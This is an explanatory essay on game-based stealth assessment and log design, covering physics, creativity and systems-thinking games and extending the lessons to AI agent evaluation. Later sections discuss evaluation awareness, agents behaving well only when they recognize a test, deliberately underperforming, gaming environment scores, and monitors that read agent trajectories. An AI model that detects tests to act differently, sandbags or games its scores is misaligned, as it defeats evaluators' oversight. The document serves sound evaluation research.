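With a correlation of 0.40, a student in the top half on the game has about a 63% chance of being in the top half on the test, compared with 50% by chance, if both measures follow the usual bell curve. The game score could help a teacher decide which students to check on, but it isn't accurate enough to use for a grade.

The team wrote the outside test itself and illustrated the questions with pictures and videos from the game, which might raise the correlation by rewarding familiarity with the game. This can't explain much of the correlation, since the test that students took before playing gave nearly the same result. The paper reports only how each topic estimate correlated with questions on the same topic, not with questions on other topics. If the torque estimate correlated just as well with questions on energy, it would be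 measuring general ability, and it would mislead a teacher who used it to plan a lesson on torque.

The study also used the estimates to pick levels for one group, updating the choice as the estimates changed, while a second group followed a fixed order and a third chose freely. Their average gains on the 18-question test were 0.47, 0.59 and 0.84 points, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The control group did not improve. More accurate estimates might have given the first group an advantage, but the comparison was a weak test of this because the fixed-order group could skip levels and all three groups could open the same help.

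### Persistence and creativity from the same play

The early version of the game assessed physics, persistence and creativity at once. Matthew Ventura and Shute measured persistence by the time 154 students spent on problems, including ones they failed to solve, and checked this against a separate persistence task. They reported that their measure predicted how much physics students learned, even after allowing for what they knew at the start. Time on a level was therefore the main evidence of persistence, although it was poor evidence of physics understanding.

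The creativity study had 167 students in grades 8 and 9. *Stealth assessment* (Rahimi and Shute, 2023) describes a model that split creativity into fluency (producing many ideas), flexibility (using different kinds of ideas) and originality (producing rare ones). The software measured fluency with counts such as the number of objects drawn per solved problem. For originality, it compared the ball's path with the path the designers expected, and counted a larger difference as more original. A ball that hit the balloon by accident after bouncing around would presumably count as original too.

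The outside measure was a standard exercise in which students have one minute to list uses for a common object, such as a rubber band. The game's creativity estimate correlated 0.18 with both the number of uses students listed and the originality of their best ideas. With 167 students, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.32. Rahimi and Shute conclude that the game's measure is valid but has room for improvement, though the data would also fit a measure that is only slightly better than nothing.

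The creativity estimate predicted how many silver coins a student earned, but not how many gold ones. This is partly because the game awards gold for using few objects, while the fluency score goes up when a student draws more of them. The researchers had also promised an extra $25 gift card to whoever collected the most gold, which gave students a reason to avoid the behavior that the creativity model measured.

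### Plants vs. Zombies 2 and Portal 2

Building a game is expensive, and many students already play commercial ones. In Plants vs. Zombies 2, players place plants on a lawn to stop zombies from reaching their house. Some plants attack, some slow the zombies down, and some produce "sun", which players use to get more plants. Shute, Moore and Wang used a slightly modified version of the game to measure problem solving (*Measuring Problem Solving Skills in Plants vs. Zombies 2*, 2015).

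The researchers divided problem solving into four parts and measured them with 32 indicators: 7 for analyzing the situation, 7 for planning, 14 for using tools well and 4 for monitoring progress. One planning indicator is whether the player puts sun producers at the back, attackers in the middle and defenders in front. A monitoring indicator is whether the player digs up sunflowers and replaces them with attacking plants once zombies outnumber plants by more than two to one. Many indicators apply only on some levels, so the researchers built a separate Bayesian network for each of the 42 levels.

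Ten undergraduates played for 90 minutes and then took MicroDYN, a computer test in which people work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and then try to control it. Their game and MicroDYN scores correlated at 0.74, but with ten people the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers noted the small sample, the short playing time and that the game-based test was meant for middle-school students. They had a study of 200 middle-school students under way, but Rahimi and Shute's list of validation studies gives 47 seventh-graders for the 2016 work on the modified game.

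A larger sample would not solve another problem with the indicators. They describe good play in this particular game, so someone who has played it for months will show many of them out of habit and would be rated a good problem solver. Evaluators of AI agents face the same problem with any popular game, since a language model's training data probably includes strategy guides for it.

The team could work with this game only because GlassLab, the group behind SimCityEDU, had access to its source code and could change what the log recorded. Even so, the researchers dropped indicators that were too vague or too hard to implement. Rahimi and Shute write that researchers can rarely get a commercial game's code and cannot expand the game to cover every part of an ability, so they end up measuring the parts for which the game already provides evidence. In Physics Playground, the team filled the gap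 in the game's coverage of Newton's laws by inventing a new type of level, which is rarely possible in someone else's game.

Portal 2, in which players solve puzzles by opening linked doorways in walls and floors, is the other commercial game that Shute's group often cites. In *The Power of Play*, Shute, Ventura and Fengfeng Ke (2015) randomly assigned 77 undergraduates to eight hours of Portal 2 or of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games. The Portal 2 players did better on tests of problem solving, spatial skill and persistence. Those tests were given outside the game, so the study is evidence about how Portal 2 affects players and does not show that a log of their play can measure them.

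### How strong the evidence is

| Study | Players | What the game estimated | Outside measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shute and Moore | 168 at most | Physics | Written test before play | 0.41 |
| Shute and colleagues (2020) | 199 at most | Physics | Written tests before and after play | 0.36 and 0.40 |
| Rahimi and Shute | 167 | Creativity | Listing uses for objects | 0.18 and 0.18 |
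| Shute, Moore and Wang | 10 | Problem solving | MicroDYN | 0.74 |

Shute or a close colleague helped design every game assessment in the table and run the study that checked it. That is normal for a young method, and Rahimi and Shute say that most of its uses so far have been in research laboratories. Their review found about 100 studies from the past decade, in fields from medicine to computer science, and most of the reported correlations with outside measures were between 0.1 and 0.6. Rahimi and Shute are also developers of the method, and their review would not include unpublished correlations.

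*Validity of a Content Agnostic Game Based Stealth Assessment* (Verma, Amresh and colleagues, 2021) reports a check by a separate group at Arizona State University. In their game, Chemo-o-crypt, players run and jump to collect the letters that solve a code or the molecules that balance a chemical equation, while avoiding wrong ones. The game used one Bayesian network for both subjects, and its estimates correlated 0.46 with a later written test on codes and 0.36 with one on chemistry, about the same as the physics results.

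Some details weaken that support. Of the 172 students recruited, 61 did not finish, possibly because of bugs and display problems, so the correlations describe only the 111 who did. The network also used each student's written pretest score, although this moved the starting estimate only between 0.40 and 0.60. The rest of its evidence came from in-game quiz answers and wrong items picked up. In the network's table for the later levels, a correct quiz answer has probability 0.92 for a player who knows the material and 0.75 for one who does not, so it hardly changes the estimate. One of the pick-up events has probability 0.00 for a player who knows the material and 0.64 for one who does not. A knowledgeable player who mistimes a jump and lands on the wrong molecule would therefore lose almost all credit on that level for an error in using the controls, not in chemistry.

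Rahimi and colleagues argue that small correlations should not count against the method, because a game captures more of how people work than a multiple-choice test does, so the two should agree only in part. They have a point, since if the game agreed perfectly with the written test, the only reason to use it would be that students prefer it. But the same argument could excuse almost any result, because a high correlation could be taken to confirm the method and a low one to show that it measures something deeper. To tell whether a low correlation counts against the game, researchers would need a third measure that both tests should predict, such as whether students can build a working machine in a laboratory. If the game predicted that better than the written test did, the low correlation would suggest that the game measures something the written test misses. None of the studies above made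 that comparison.

The next step may be to let language models do part of the scoring. Shute and Rahimi suggest using a model with a rubric to score material that fixed rules handle badly, such as written explanations, diagrams and designs. This would reduce the labor of writing rules, which Rahimi and Shute list as one of the method's main drawbacks. But it would give up an advantage that Rahimi and colleagues claim for ECD, that anyone can trace the reasoning from an action to a score. A critic can read the pendulum rule and find a pendulum that it misses. To check a model's scoring, the critic would have to compare many of its judgments with those of human raters, and do so again whenever the model changed.

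### Two meanings of hidden

Rahimi and Shute say that in stealth assessment, the fact of assessment "is not hidden" from the students. In the 2020 study, parents signed consent forms and students signed their own agreement. The game also has a screen that shows players their current estimate for each physics concept as a bar. The test is hidden only in the sense that the measurement does not interrupt the activity. A test can also be hidden in the sense that the examinee does not know about it at all.

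The objection to hidden testing of people concerns the second sense. Once the testing software is in a game, a school or a publisher could run it without telling anyone. Shute and Moore list the freedom to fail among the things that make play valuable, and players would lose that freedom if they knew that every failed attempt went on a permanent record. The log can also support conclusions that players would not expect, such as an estimate of their persistence, and someone who agrees to play a physics game has not obviously agreed to that.

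Defenders can reply that teachers already watch students all day and form opinions about their persistence without asking permission, and that a written model at least lets students see and dispute the result. They can add that the estimates are meant to help the student, not to rank anyone. This reply seems adequate when students see their estimates and only the teacher uses them. It doesn't cover estimates that leave the classroom, for instance to an employer, because the student then suffers from errors in a measure that correlates 0.4, or 0.18, with the alternative measures.

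### When the examinee is an AI agent

An AI agent is easy to measure unobtrusively, because the harness can log every tool call without slowing the agent down or interrupting it with a questionnaire. It is harder to keep the agent from recognizing that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass the test and fail in use.

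*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat. This is a particular problem for interactive tests, which produce agent transcripts. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may be better at spotting tests.

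The study measured whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and a model could be good at that without ever changing its behavior. Noticing a test also matters less for claims about skill. A student who knows about a physics test can try harder, but cannot suddenly understand torque. An agent that notices a test of its networking skill is in much the same position, unless it has some reason to do badly on purpose. When the claim is about a disposition, such as whether the agent stays within its permissions when nobody seems to be checking, noticing the test could change the result completely.

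An obvious remedy is to watch agents during ordinary deployment, where there is no test to notice. This resembles stealth assessment in that measurement happens during an activity that goes on for its own sake, but it lacks the task model. The designers of Physics Playground built each level to gather evidence about a particular concept, and they knew what a good solution looked like. In deployment, users choose the tasks, nobody has written down the correct result, and two agents may get quite different work. When the physics team found that its levels hardly covered Newton's third law, it built more that did. An evaluator who finds that last month's users never put an agent in a tempting situation has to wait until a user does.

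Waiting for rare behavior to appear can take a long time. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator who reads 1,000 trajectories has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing harmful. A designed test could put the agent in the risky situation a thousand times in an afternoon, and any damage would be confined to a simulation.

A closer counterpart would be to place designed tasks with known answers among an agent's ordinary work. The evaluator would still control the evidence, and the agent would have fewer clues that anything was unusual. The planted tasks would have to match real ones in small details, such as untidy files and half-finished instructions. An evaluator could check the match by asking a model to tell the two apart, as Needham and colleagues did.

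The consent objection also applies here, because a deployed agent's trajectories contain its users' messages, files and mistakes. Users who asked an agent to fix a network have not clearly agreed to let strangers read the log. Planted tasks avoid this problem because the evaluator writes them, but someone still has to look at real work first to make the tasks match it.

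## SimCityEDU and the design of its log files

GlassLab was a research and development group that adapted commercial games for classrooms, built new ones, and tried to measure learning with both. It had access to the source code of Plants vs. Zombies 2. The Gates and MacArthur foundations funded it. Its partners were the Institute of Play, a game-design organization; Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes SimCity; and the testing organizations ETS and Pearson. On November 7, 2013, EA's *GlassLab Launches SimCityEDU* (2013) announced the release of GlassLab's first product, SimCityEDU: Pollution Challenge!

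In SimCity, players plan, build and run a city, which keeps changing even when they do nothing. To interpret an action, a tester has to know the city's condition at that moment. This makes the game useful for explaining what a log should contain.

### Jobs and pollution in Jackson City

SimCityEDU consists of missions set in cities that already have a pollution problem. *Psychometric Considerations In Game-Based Assessment* (Mislevy, Oranje and colleagues, 2014) gives a long technical account of the game, with Jackson City, one of the harder missions, as the main example. The player, as mayor, must reduce air pollution while adding jobs. She can bulldoze buildings, rezone parts of the city, build coal, wind and solar plants, and open maps that show where the pollution comes from. Simulated residents complain about smog, unemployment and power cuts.

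First-time players often notice the dark clouds over the coal plants and bulldoze the plants right away. Better players realize that the plants also keep factories running, and the best ones change the mix of jobs as well.

| Strategy | Pollution | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldoze the coal plants at once | Meets the target | Fall, because factories lose power and close |
| Build wind and solar power, then close the coal plants | Falls | Hold up |
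| Do the same, and rezone so that fewer jobs depend on heavy industry | Falls further | Hold up or grow, which earns the top scores |

SimCityEDU is meant to measure systems thinking, the ability to understand and change a system in which several variables affect one another. GlassLab described this ability as a five-level progression. At the lowest level, players are hardly aware of the variables that drive the result. At the highest, they adjust several variables together to move one or more outcomes. The missions become more complex along with the levels, because a student can show advanced thinking only on a problem that needs it. The Jackson City mission requires level 4.

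The game reported results to teachers through dashboards. According to Education Week (2013), a student who showed a good grasp of systems with several variables might get a rating of 4, while one who kept trying to bulldoze all the plants would stay at 1. About 200 teachers tested the game before its release, according to the same article.

A rating of 1 could be wrong for several reasons. Mislevy notes that a student who can reason at level 4 elsewhere may do badly in Jackson City because he doesn't know the interface, missed necessary information, or misunderstood the problem. SimCity also gives players a lot of freedom, so a child might bulldoze power plants for fun. A teacher who sees only the rating cannot tell that child from one who misunderstands the city.

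### Two sources of evidence

One source of evidence is a diagram that students draw before and after the mission. They place factors such as coal plants on the screen, join them with arrows to jobs and pollution, and mark each arrow as an increase or a decrease. For scoring, the software reduces the diagram to a table with one entry for each possible arrow. The entries are category labels that can't be meaningfully added: 0 for no arrow, 1 for a positive effect and 2 for a negative one.

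Five factors allow 20 possible arrows and about 3.5 billion diagrams, which scoring rules reduce to a few levels. The score for the main observable, MultivariateThinking, depends on how the diagram is organized and how many factors the student has linked to both jobs and pollution. A separate three-level accuracy score depends on whether the direct links are correct for neither outcome, one or both.

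The other source is the city itself. The observable JobsPollutionEndstate records which of five regions on a graph contains the final levels of jobs and pollution. As in the Packet Tracer exam, this scores the finished product. A statistical model can then combine the observables to estimate SystemModeling, a hidden variable with five levels like the ones in the progression.

The diagram is easier to interpret than the final city, because a student who links coal plants to both jobs and pollution has stated a belief about the system. But drawing it interrupts the game, and Mislevy and colleagues call it a weak connection between play and assessment. The final city is a direct product of play, but students can reach the same result in many ways, some of which require little understanding.

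SimCityEDU's game designers and test designers had several conflicts. Giving players more freedom makes a game more engaging but their results harder to compare. Realistic residents help players care about the city, but some students may respond to the story more than others, which adds construct-irrelevant variance (score differences unrelated to the skill being tested). The game shows a pop-up hint when a player has not opened an important map or tool within a set time. A player who opens the pollution map after a hint gives weaker evidence of planning than one who opens it unprompted, so the log has to record the hint as well as the click.

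### What the playtests found

In an early version of Jackson City, the team defined success as low pollution and plenty of jobs. Players were meant to do this by removing coal plants and zoning land for commerce. A plot of playtest data showed that many players ended with plenty of jobs after little or no zoning. The team reexamined the rules that generated the jobs and extensively redesigned the tasks. A pass rate would not have revealed the problem, because these players had met the stated goal.

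Evaluators of AI agents should expect the same kind of failure, because agents can score well in ways that an environment's designers did not foresee. GlassLab found the failure in SimCityEDU by comparing the outcome with the actions that were supposed to cause it. An evaluator could, for example, count how many agents passed a repair task without opening the faulty file.

Another plot compared players' first actions with their final pollution. Players who began by bulldozing coal plants or removing residential zones typically ended with low pollution. Taken alone, this would make bulldozing look like a good opening move, although it often causes the city to lose jobs. The team also considered the order of actions as evidence, since bulldozing coal plants before building cleaner power may indicate that a player understands only the link between coal and pollution.

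These results concern relationships inside one game. They helped the team fix its tasks and choose observables, but they cannot show that a student who reaches level 3 in Jackson City reasons at level 3 about anything else. Mislevy and colleagues call that kind of transfer "quite another matter" and say it may depend on how students learn to apply their understanding in other settings. A direct test would give the same students a problem with a similar structure but a different subject, such as managing a fishery, and check whether their levels in the game predict how well they do.

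For this reason, their recommendations depend on the stakes. A teacher who sees a strange rating can talk to the student, so moderate errors do little harm. They think games could contribute to a course grade if students already knew the topic and the interface. They advise against using games in state accountability tests unconnected to what a class is studying, because unfamiliar controls and large differences between tasks would affect the scores too much.

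### One bulldozed coal plant, logged badly and well

Most of the evidence in SimCityEDU depends on the log. Mislevy and colleagues print a sample with two events a minute apart. One records the city's air pollution as 28439385, with no unit. The other records that a player called bob bulldozed a coal plant, and gives the plant's identifier and position. The entries show who destroyed what, but not whether the city had any other source of power.

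The table below uses invented values to show what would make such an event usable.

| Field | Poor record | Usable record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3:58 | 15:58:54, 412 seconds into the mission |
| Actor | None | Player 17, second attempt |
| Action | Bulldoze | Bulldoze, completed |
| Object | Plant | Coal plant 3, output 80 megawatts |
| State before | None | Supply 120 megawatts, demand 100, pollution index 74 |
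| State after | None | Supply 40 megawatts, demand 100, pollution index 74 |
| Version | None | Game build 1.4, log format 2 |

The usable record shows that the player left the city 60 megawatts short. Suppose another player had built 90 megawatts of wind power before bulldozing the same plant. Supply would have dropped from 210 megawatts to 130, still above demand, and she would have closed a plant the city no longer needed. The poor record would be identical for both players.

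This matters for the statistics because an action is evidence only if strong and weak players take it at different rates. The hypothetical rates below are for the first coal plant each player bulldozes.

| What the log records | Strong players | Weak players | Effect on odds that the player is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozed after replacing the power | 60% | 20% | Multiplies them by 3 |
| Bulldozed before replacing the power | 10% | 50% | Multiplies them by 0.2 |
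| Bulldozed, with no record of the power supply | 70% | 70% | No change |

An event logged without the state of the city is worthless as evidence, but either form of the event is highly informative once the state is known. No later statistical method can recover the difference between the two forms from a log that omits the state.

The version number matters because GlassLab redesigned the game, after which the same zoning decisions could produce a different number of jobs. An analyst who pooled logs from the two versions without knowing this might conclude that later players were worse at planning.

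Some effects also happen too late to appear in the "state after" field. In the example, the pollution index is still 74 right after the demolition because smog takes time to clear, and jobs disappear only once factories have run short of power. GlassLab therefore added a "heartbeat", a record of the city's main measures every 30 seconds of game time, which let analysts distinguish bulldozing in a badly polluted city from bulldozing in a clean one.

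A heartbeat that records the game's state every 30 seconds can miss short events, such as a power cut that the player causes and fixes 20 seconds later. The last reading before an action may also be almost 30 seconds old, so it may not include a wind farm the player has built since. Recording the relevant state at every action solves both problems, and the heartbeat remains useful for tracking slow changes.

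A log also needs to record what players could have done. Mislevy and colleagues illustrate this with Hydrive, a training system for finding faults in aircraft hydraulics. One student makes 12 tests that each rule out a large part of the problem, and another makes 6, but the first had 20 opportunities to make such a test and the second had only 7. The second student therefore used a larger share of the opportunities, 86% compared with 60%. For an AI agent, the log needs to record which tools were available at each step, because never running the test suite is a poor choice only if the harness allowed the agent to run tests.

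### How much to record

GlassLab's general manager, Jessica Lindl, told Games and Learning that the team was tracking every hover of the mouse over an object, every click and every decision. Mislevy and colleagues write more cautiously in their technical account, describing capturing everything as a natural first impulse that has drawbacks. The programmers who add events to the log are often the same people who build the game. Very fine detail also makes the data harder to use, and each extra detail adds less.

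The procedure started with every action the designers already expected to count as evidence. The recommended next step is to watch people of different skill levels play, on video or while thinking aloud, and check that the log captures the moments an observer would use to judge them. If an observer can see that a player has noticed the pollution map but the log has no record of it, the log needs another event.

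For AI agents, storage is less of a constraint, since most of the record is text that the harness already handles. Recording the state of the environment is more expensive. Saving a copy of a whole database after each tool call might cost more than running the agent, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which parts of the state could affect how an action is interpreted. These might be the changed files and test results in a coding task, or the customer's record and the payments made in a customer-service task.

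### A common format for events

Even a complete log may be hard to analyze if every game names its events differently. *Taming Log Files From Game/Simulation-Based Assessments* (Hao, Smith and colleagues, 2016) proposed a generic format for such logs and a Python package of analysis tools, glassPy, which it demonstrated on SimCityEDU data. Four of the five researchers had already described a similar format in an ETS patent application, *Systems and Methods for Designing, Parsing and Mining of Game Log Files* (Hao, von Davier and colleagues, 2015).

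The basic unit in the patent's format is a session, meaning one occasion on which a person plays. A session has an identifier, a player and an attempt number, and it contains a list of events. Each event has these fields:

- what happened
- where in the game it happened
- when it started and, if relevant, when it ended
- who or what caused it
- who or what it was directed at
- what resulted

The actor can be the player, a character or the system. If a player tries to open a hotel room door, the door is the target and the result is whether it opened. The designers recommend storing facts that cannot be worked out from other facts. For example, if the log records when each event starts and ends, an analyst can calculate durations later.

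Developers can add their own fields as name-value pairs. The patent's example uses one to record that the player came from the airport. The fixed fields include neither the state before an event nor a software version, so both would have to go into these optional pairs. This keeps the format usable for many games, but developers have to remember to record the two things that the bulldozing example most needs. They might also name the same field differently, such as "power" in one game and "supply_mw" in another, so a tool written for one game would not find the field in the other.

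A validator, a program that checks a file against the format, rejects logs with missing or misplaced fields, such as an event with no actor, before any analysis begins. It cannot detect when an event is logged with the wrong actor, for instance when a demolition the system carried out is attributed to the player, so someone still has to compare a sample of logs with recordings of the sessions.

Once the logs have a known structure, the analysis tools can work on any of them. One tool counts short sequences of consecutive events. Another finds every event within a given time of some other event, such as everything a player did in the minute before bulldozing a plant. A third measures the edit distance between a player's sequence and a reference sequence, most commonly defined as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

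Suppose the reference solution for a small city is to build two wind farms, close the coal plant and rezone.

| Player | Actions in order | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Build, build, close, rezone | 0 |
| B | Build, build, build, close, rezone | 1 |
| C | Build, close, build, rezone | 2 |
| D | Close, build, build, rezone | 2 |

Edit distance can be a good indicator of performance. *Analyzing Process Data from Game/Scenario-Based Tasks* found a strong correlation between students' distance from the best sequence and their rubric scores on a pump-repair task from an American national assessment. But the measure compares the order of actions and ignores their consequences. In the table, players C and D get the same distance, although D left the city without power and C did not if one wind farm was enough. The measure also penalizes good solutions that are missing from the reference.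 This is a serious drawback for evaluating AI agents, which may find solutions that no human expert would choose.

Educational testing has been slow to agree on log formats. The OECD released more than 200,000 log files covering about 60,000 people from PIAAC, its international survey of adult skills. Few education researchers used such data, because the files contained a little relevant information among a mass of formatting tags. *Log and Process Data* points out that different software can also produce different events for identical test content. An expert panel therefore recommended an international standard for exchanging raw process files, according to NISS's *Release of Process Data to Researchers*.

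Agent evaluation has the same problem when two harnesses record the same action differently. One might log a file edit as a single event, while another logs a read, a write and a check. Their step counts would then differ even if the agents did the same work. To compare the logs, an evaluator first has to translate the raw events into common actions, much as the Packet Tracer team did when it tagged commands.

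### Separate files for scoring and debugging

Programmers kept logs long before testers became interested in them, mainly to find out why software had failed. In *The Evidence Trace File*, Hao and Mislevy (2018) argue that scoring differs enough from debugging to justify a separate file. A programmer tracing a crash needs memory errors and network messages, whereas a scoring expert needs to know that a player closed a coal plant while the city had spare power. They say that putting both kinds of information in one file can cause confusion and even conflict among the designers, programmers and scoring experts.

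In their proposal, the programmers have to deliver the evidence trace file as a product that meets a specification written by the test designers. The programmers may store everything else however they like. Each side can then check its own part, and a missing field counts as a fault in the file.

The specification may leave out evidence that designers didn't think of in advance. GlassLab found by exploring its data that many players got jobs without zoning, which an evidence file that recorded only the final city would have hidden. Keeping the raw log as well avoids this problem, because researchers can use the evidence file for routine scoring and check the log when a score looks odd.

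For AI agents, the two files should also be easy to connect, because a technical fault can change what the agent appears to have done. If the evidence file shows that the agent did nothing at step 14, a reader might blame the agent unless they can see in the debugging log that a server timed out at that step. Shared run and step numbers would be enough to connect the files.

### Server trouble that looks like weak play

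Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed their logs with this problem in mind in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Their agents play Werewolf, a game in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves and the other six try to identify them. Each day the players talk, accuse one another and vote someone out, and each night the werewolves choose a victim. Some of the other six have special powers, such as the witch, who can save a victim or poison a suspect.

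Only the game software has access to everyone's role. Before each decision, it sends an agent only the information its role allows, as plain text, so the agent cannot reach the hidden data. One program then extracts the intended action from the agent's reply, another puts it into a standard form, and a third checks that the rules allow it. If any of these steps fails, the software substitutes a safe legal move and the game continues.

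The substitution keeps games from crashing, but some moves in the record are then not the agent's own. If too many games run at once, the model's servers may time out, and the software will make more of these moves. A witch who would have saved the victim might do nothing because her request timed out. Her side may then lose, and someone reading only the win rate would blame her reasoning.

If a game needs 60 decisions and 2% of requests fail, about 70% of games will contain at least one move that the model did not choose. An idle night may also hurt one side more than the other. Gao and colleagues therefore record retries, response times, substituted moves and errors for each decision. They treat the number of games running at once as an experimental variable, and they analyze a group of games separately if its error rate differs substantially from that of the others.

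Timeouts should count against a finished product because they affect its users, but if the claim is about the model's reasoning, the evaluator should repeat the failed run. Deleting failed runs can bias the result, because long and difficult tasks may time out more often, which would leave mostly the easier ones. Reporting the number of failures, the score with failures counted as losses, and the score with failed runs repeated lets readers choose the score they need.

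### What the Werewolf logs added to the win rate

Gao and colleagues also maintained a running estimate of what each agent should believe about the other players' roles. When a player makes an accusation, votes or dies, the software adjusts the probability that someone is a werewolf by a simple rule:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (weight of the event × direction × credibility of the source)

For example, suppose the current probability is 0.25, which gives log-odds of −1.10. An accusation with a weight of 1.5 from a source with credibility 0.8 adds 1.2 and raises the probability to about 0.53. The same accusation from a source with credibility 0.2 adds 0.3 and raises it to about 0.31. The designers choose the weights, which may be inaccurate, but a reader of the log can trace each change in belief to an event.

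The main comparison paired 200 games in which the agents saw these estimates with 200 in which they did not, using the same random seed for both games in a pair. All the agents used the same model, deepseek-chat. The good side won 39% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' test counts only the pairs in which the two games had different winners. The value they report is consistent with about 58 pairs in which the good side won only with the estimates and 21 in which it won only without them.

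The logs give reason to doubt that the estimates helped the good players find the werewolves, though an evaluator who saw only the win rates would probably conclude that they did. Agents' actions matched the estimates' recommendations only about 21% of the time. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side, which is hard to explain if the estimates help whoever has them. The comparison group's prompt was also designed around beliefs but had the beliefs removed, which may have made that group play worse.

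Gao and colleagues therefore report the improvement as an association and leave its cause open. Their logs also show that the witch mistakenly poisoned fewer players on her own side, which win rates would not reveal. Poison is irreversible, so this could account for part of the improvement, but a count of mistakes cannot show why she became more careful.

The same records let researchers examine individual choices. Suppose the estimates point to player 3 but a villager votes for player 5. The villager may have ignored good evidence, or may have noticed something in the conversation that the rule could not represent. A werewolf might vote against a teammate to look innocent. Gao and colleagues distinguish these three cases but leave automatic sorting of large numbers of votes to future work, because someone has to judge what each mismatch in the log means.

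### Checking an automated reader

Nobody can read thousands of long trajectories closely, so evaluators want software to do it. Researchers who study students' logs have built such software for years by having people label examples and training a program to reproduce the labels. In one project that Mislevy and colleagues describe, two researchers labeled segments of students' work in a simulated science lab, noting things such as whether a student seemed to be isolating the effect of one variable. The program then learned to predict the labels from 73 simpler features, such as the number of trials and pauses. Researchers have to measure how closely such a program matches the human labels in each case.

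A language model can now read a transcript and answer questions about it without this training, but we still need to measure its errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the behavior is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 trajectories contain a harmful action, and an automated reader finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
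| No harmful action | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

This reader is right about 95% of the time, but only 27% of its flags are correct. Counting its flags would put the share of trajectories containing the action at 6.7%, when the real figure is 2%. A program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time but would find none of those trajectories.

If evaluators know the reader's two error rates, they can correct the total:

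true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the right answer. It works for the total but cannot show which flags are mistaken, so a person has to read any trajectory that will count against a particular agent. It also depends on error rates that may change when the reader is used on a new model's transcripts.

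The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate, because reviewers can read a few hundred flagged trajectories. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged trajectories contain the harmful action, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Evaluators can check for misses with less reading by adding trajectories known to contain the action and counting how many the reader finds. This tests only the forms of the behavior they thought to add, so they should still read some ordinary trajectories.

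A poor log can also mislead a reader. If the log doesn't distinguish moves the agent chose from moves the software substituted, even a perfect reader will blame the agent for both. Likewise, failing to act on a warning is the agent's mistake only if the warning reached it. Harnesses sometimes cut long messages to fit a model's input limit, so the log should contain the version the model received.

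### Minimum fields for an agent log

The fields below would let a reader reconstruct what an agent did and separate its choices from the behavior of the software around it. They extend the bulldozing record to cover problems that arise when a harness sits between the agent and the environment.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Run | Task, attempt number and random seed |
| Versions | Model, harness, instructions, environment, scorer and log format |
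| Time and order | Step number, start and end of each event |
| Actor | Agent, user, environment, or the harness acting on the agent's behalf |
| Input | The text that the model received after any cuts, and the tools it could use |
| Output | The model's reply before the harness changed or interpreted it |
| Action and object | What the harness carried out, and on which file, record or device |
| State | The relevant parts of the environment before and after the action, plus regular readings if the environment changes by itself |
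| Result | The reply that the agent received, including error messages |
| Failures | Timeouts, retries, rejected actions and substituted moves |
| Load | Number of runs at the same time and response time for each request |
| Scoring | Each check and its result, stored where the agent cannot read it |

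## MicroDYN, short tasks in which an unknown system must be explored

A student who plays Jackson City leaves a detailed log, but all of it concerns one city. German psychologists had met the same limitation decades earlier with Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. Participants governed it as mayor for ten simulated years, which took ten hours. Dörner and Funke (2017) report in *Complex Problem Solving* that the ability to stay calm and to switch easily between analytic and more holistic thinking predicted who would govern well, while conventional intelligence tests did not.

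MicroDYN uses about ten tiny systems instead of the town and gives examinees a few minutes on each. Samuel Greiff and Joachim Funke developed it at Heidelberg University. Shute's group used it to check their Plants vs. Zombies 2 measure.

### From one town to many small systems

Greiff and Funke (2008), in *Measuring Complex Problem Solving*, criticized the older simulations for "one-item-testing". Each session covers a single scenario, however long it lasts, and asking several questions about that scenario doesn't help much because the answers depend on one another. For example, a test-taker playing a mayor who misjudges the town's finances in the first year will look weak for the next nine.

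Scores from a single scenario are also unreliable, which may explain the Lohhausen result. Random error in a score lowers its correlation with other measures. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and governing skill is 0.6, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the simulation has a reliability of 0.4. Researchers will then observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36, which a small study could easily miss. *The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the low correlations between early simulations and other abilities partly to poor reliability. It also reports that later, better-built scenarios correlated moderately to strongly with those abilities.

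Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke (2012), in *Dynamic Problem Solving*, describe a second problem. Researchers had built their simulations without a common framework, so results from different studies were hard to compare. MicroDYN addresses both problems by giving each examinee several unrelated tasks, all built from the same kind of equation. In the 2008 design, an examinee worked on 8 to 12 systems for about six minutes each. The systems have everyday cover stories, such as feeding cats or mixing a perfume.

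### Two dials and two readings

A MicroDYN system has inputs, which the examinee sets, and outputs, which she can only watch. The equations are linear, so the next value of each output is a weighted sum of the current inputs and outputs. The examinee sees the numbers but not the weights. Suppose a system has inputs A and B, outputs Y and Z, and these equations:

next Y = Y + 4A + 3B

next Z = 1.1Z + 5B

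A affects only Y, and B affects both outputs. Z also grows by 10% each round whatever the examinee does. In other systems, one output may affect another.

MicroDYN examinees have 180 seconds to explore the system, during which they draw arrows between the variables to show which ones they think affect which. They then have 90 seconds to bring the outputs to target values (Funke, 2011, *Interactive Problem Solving within PISA 2012*).

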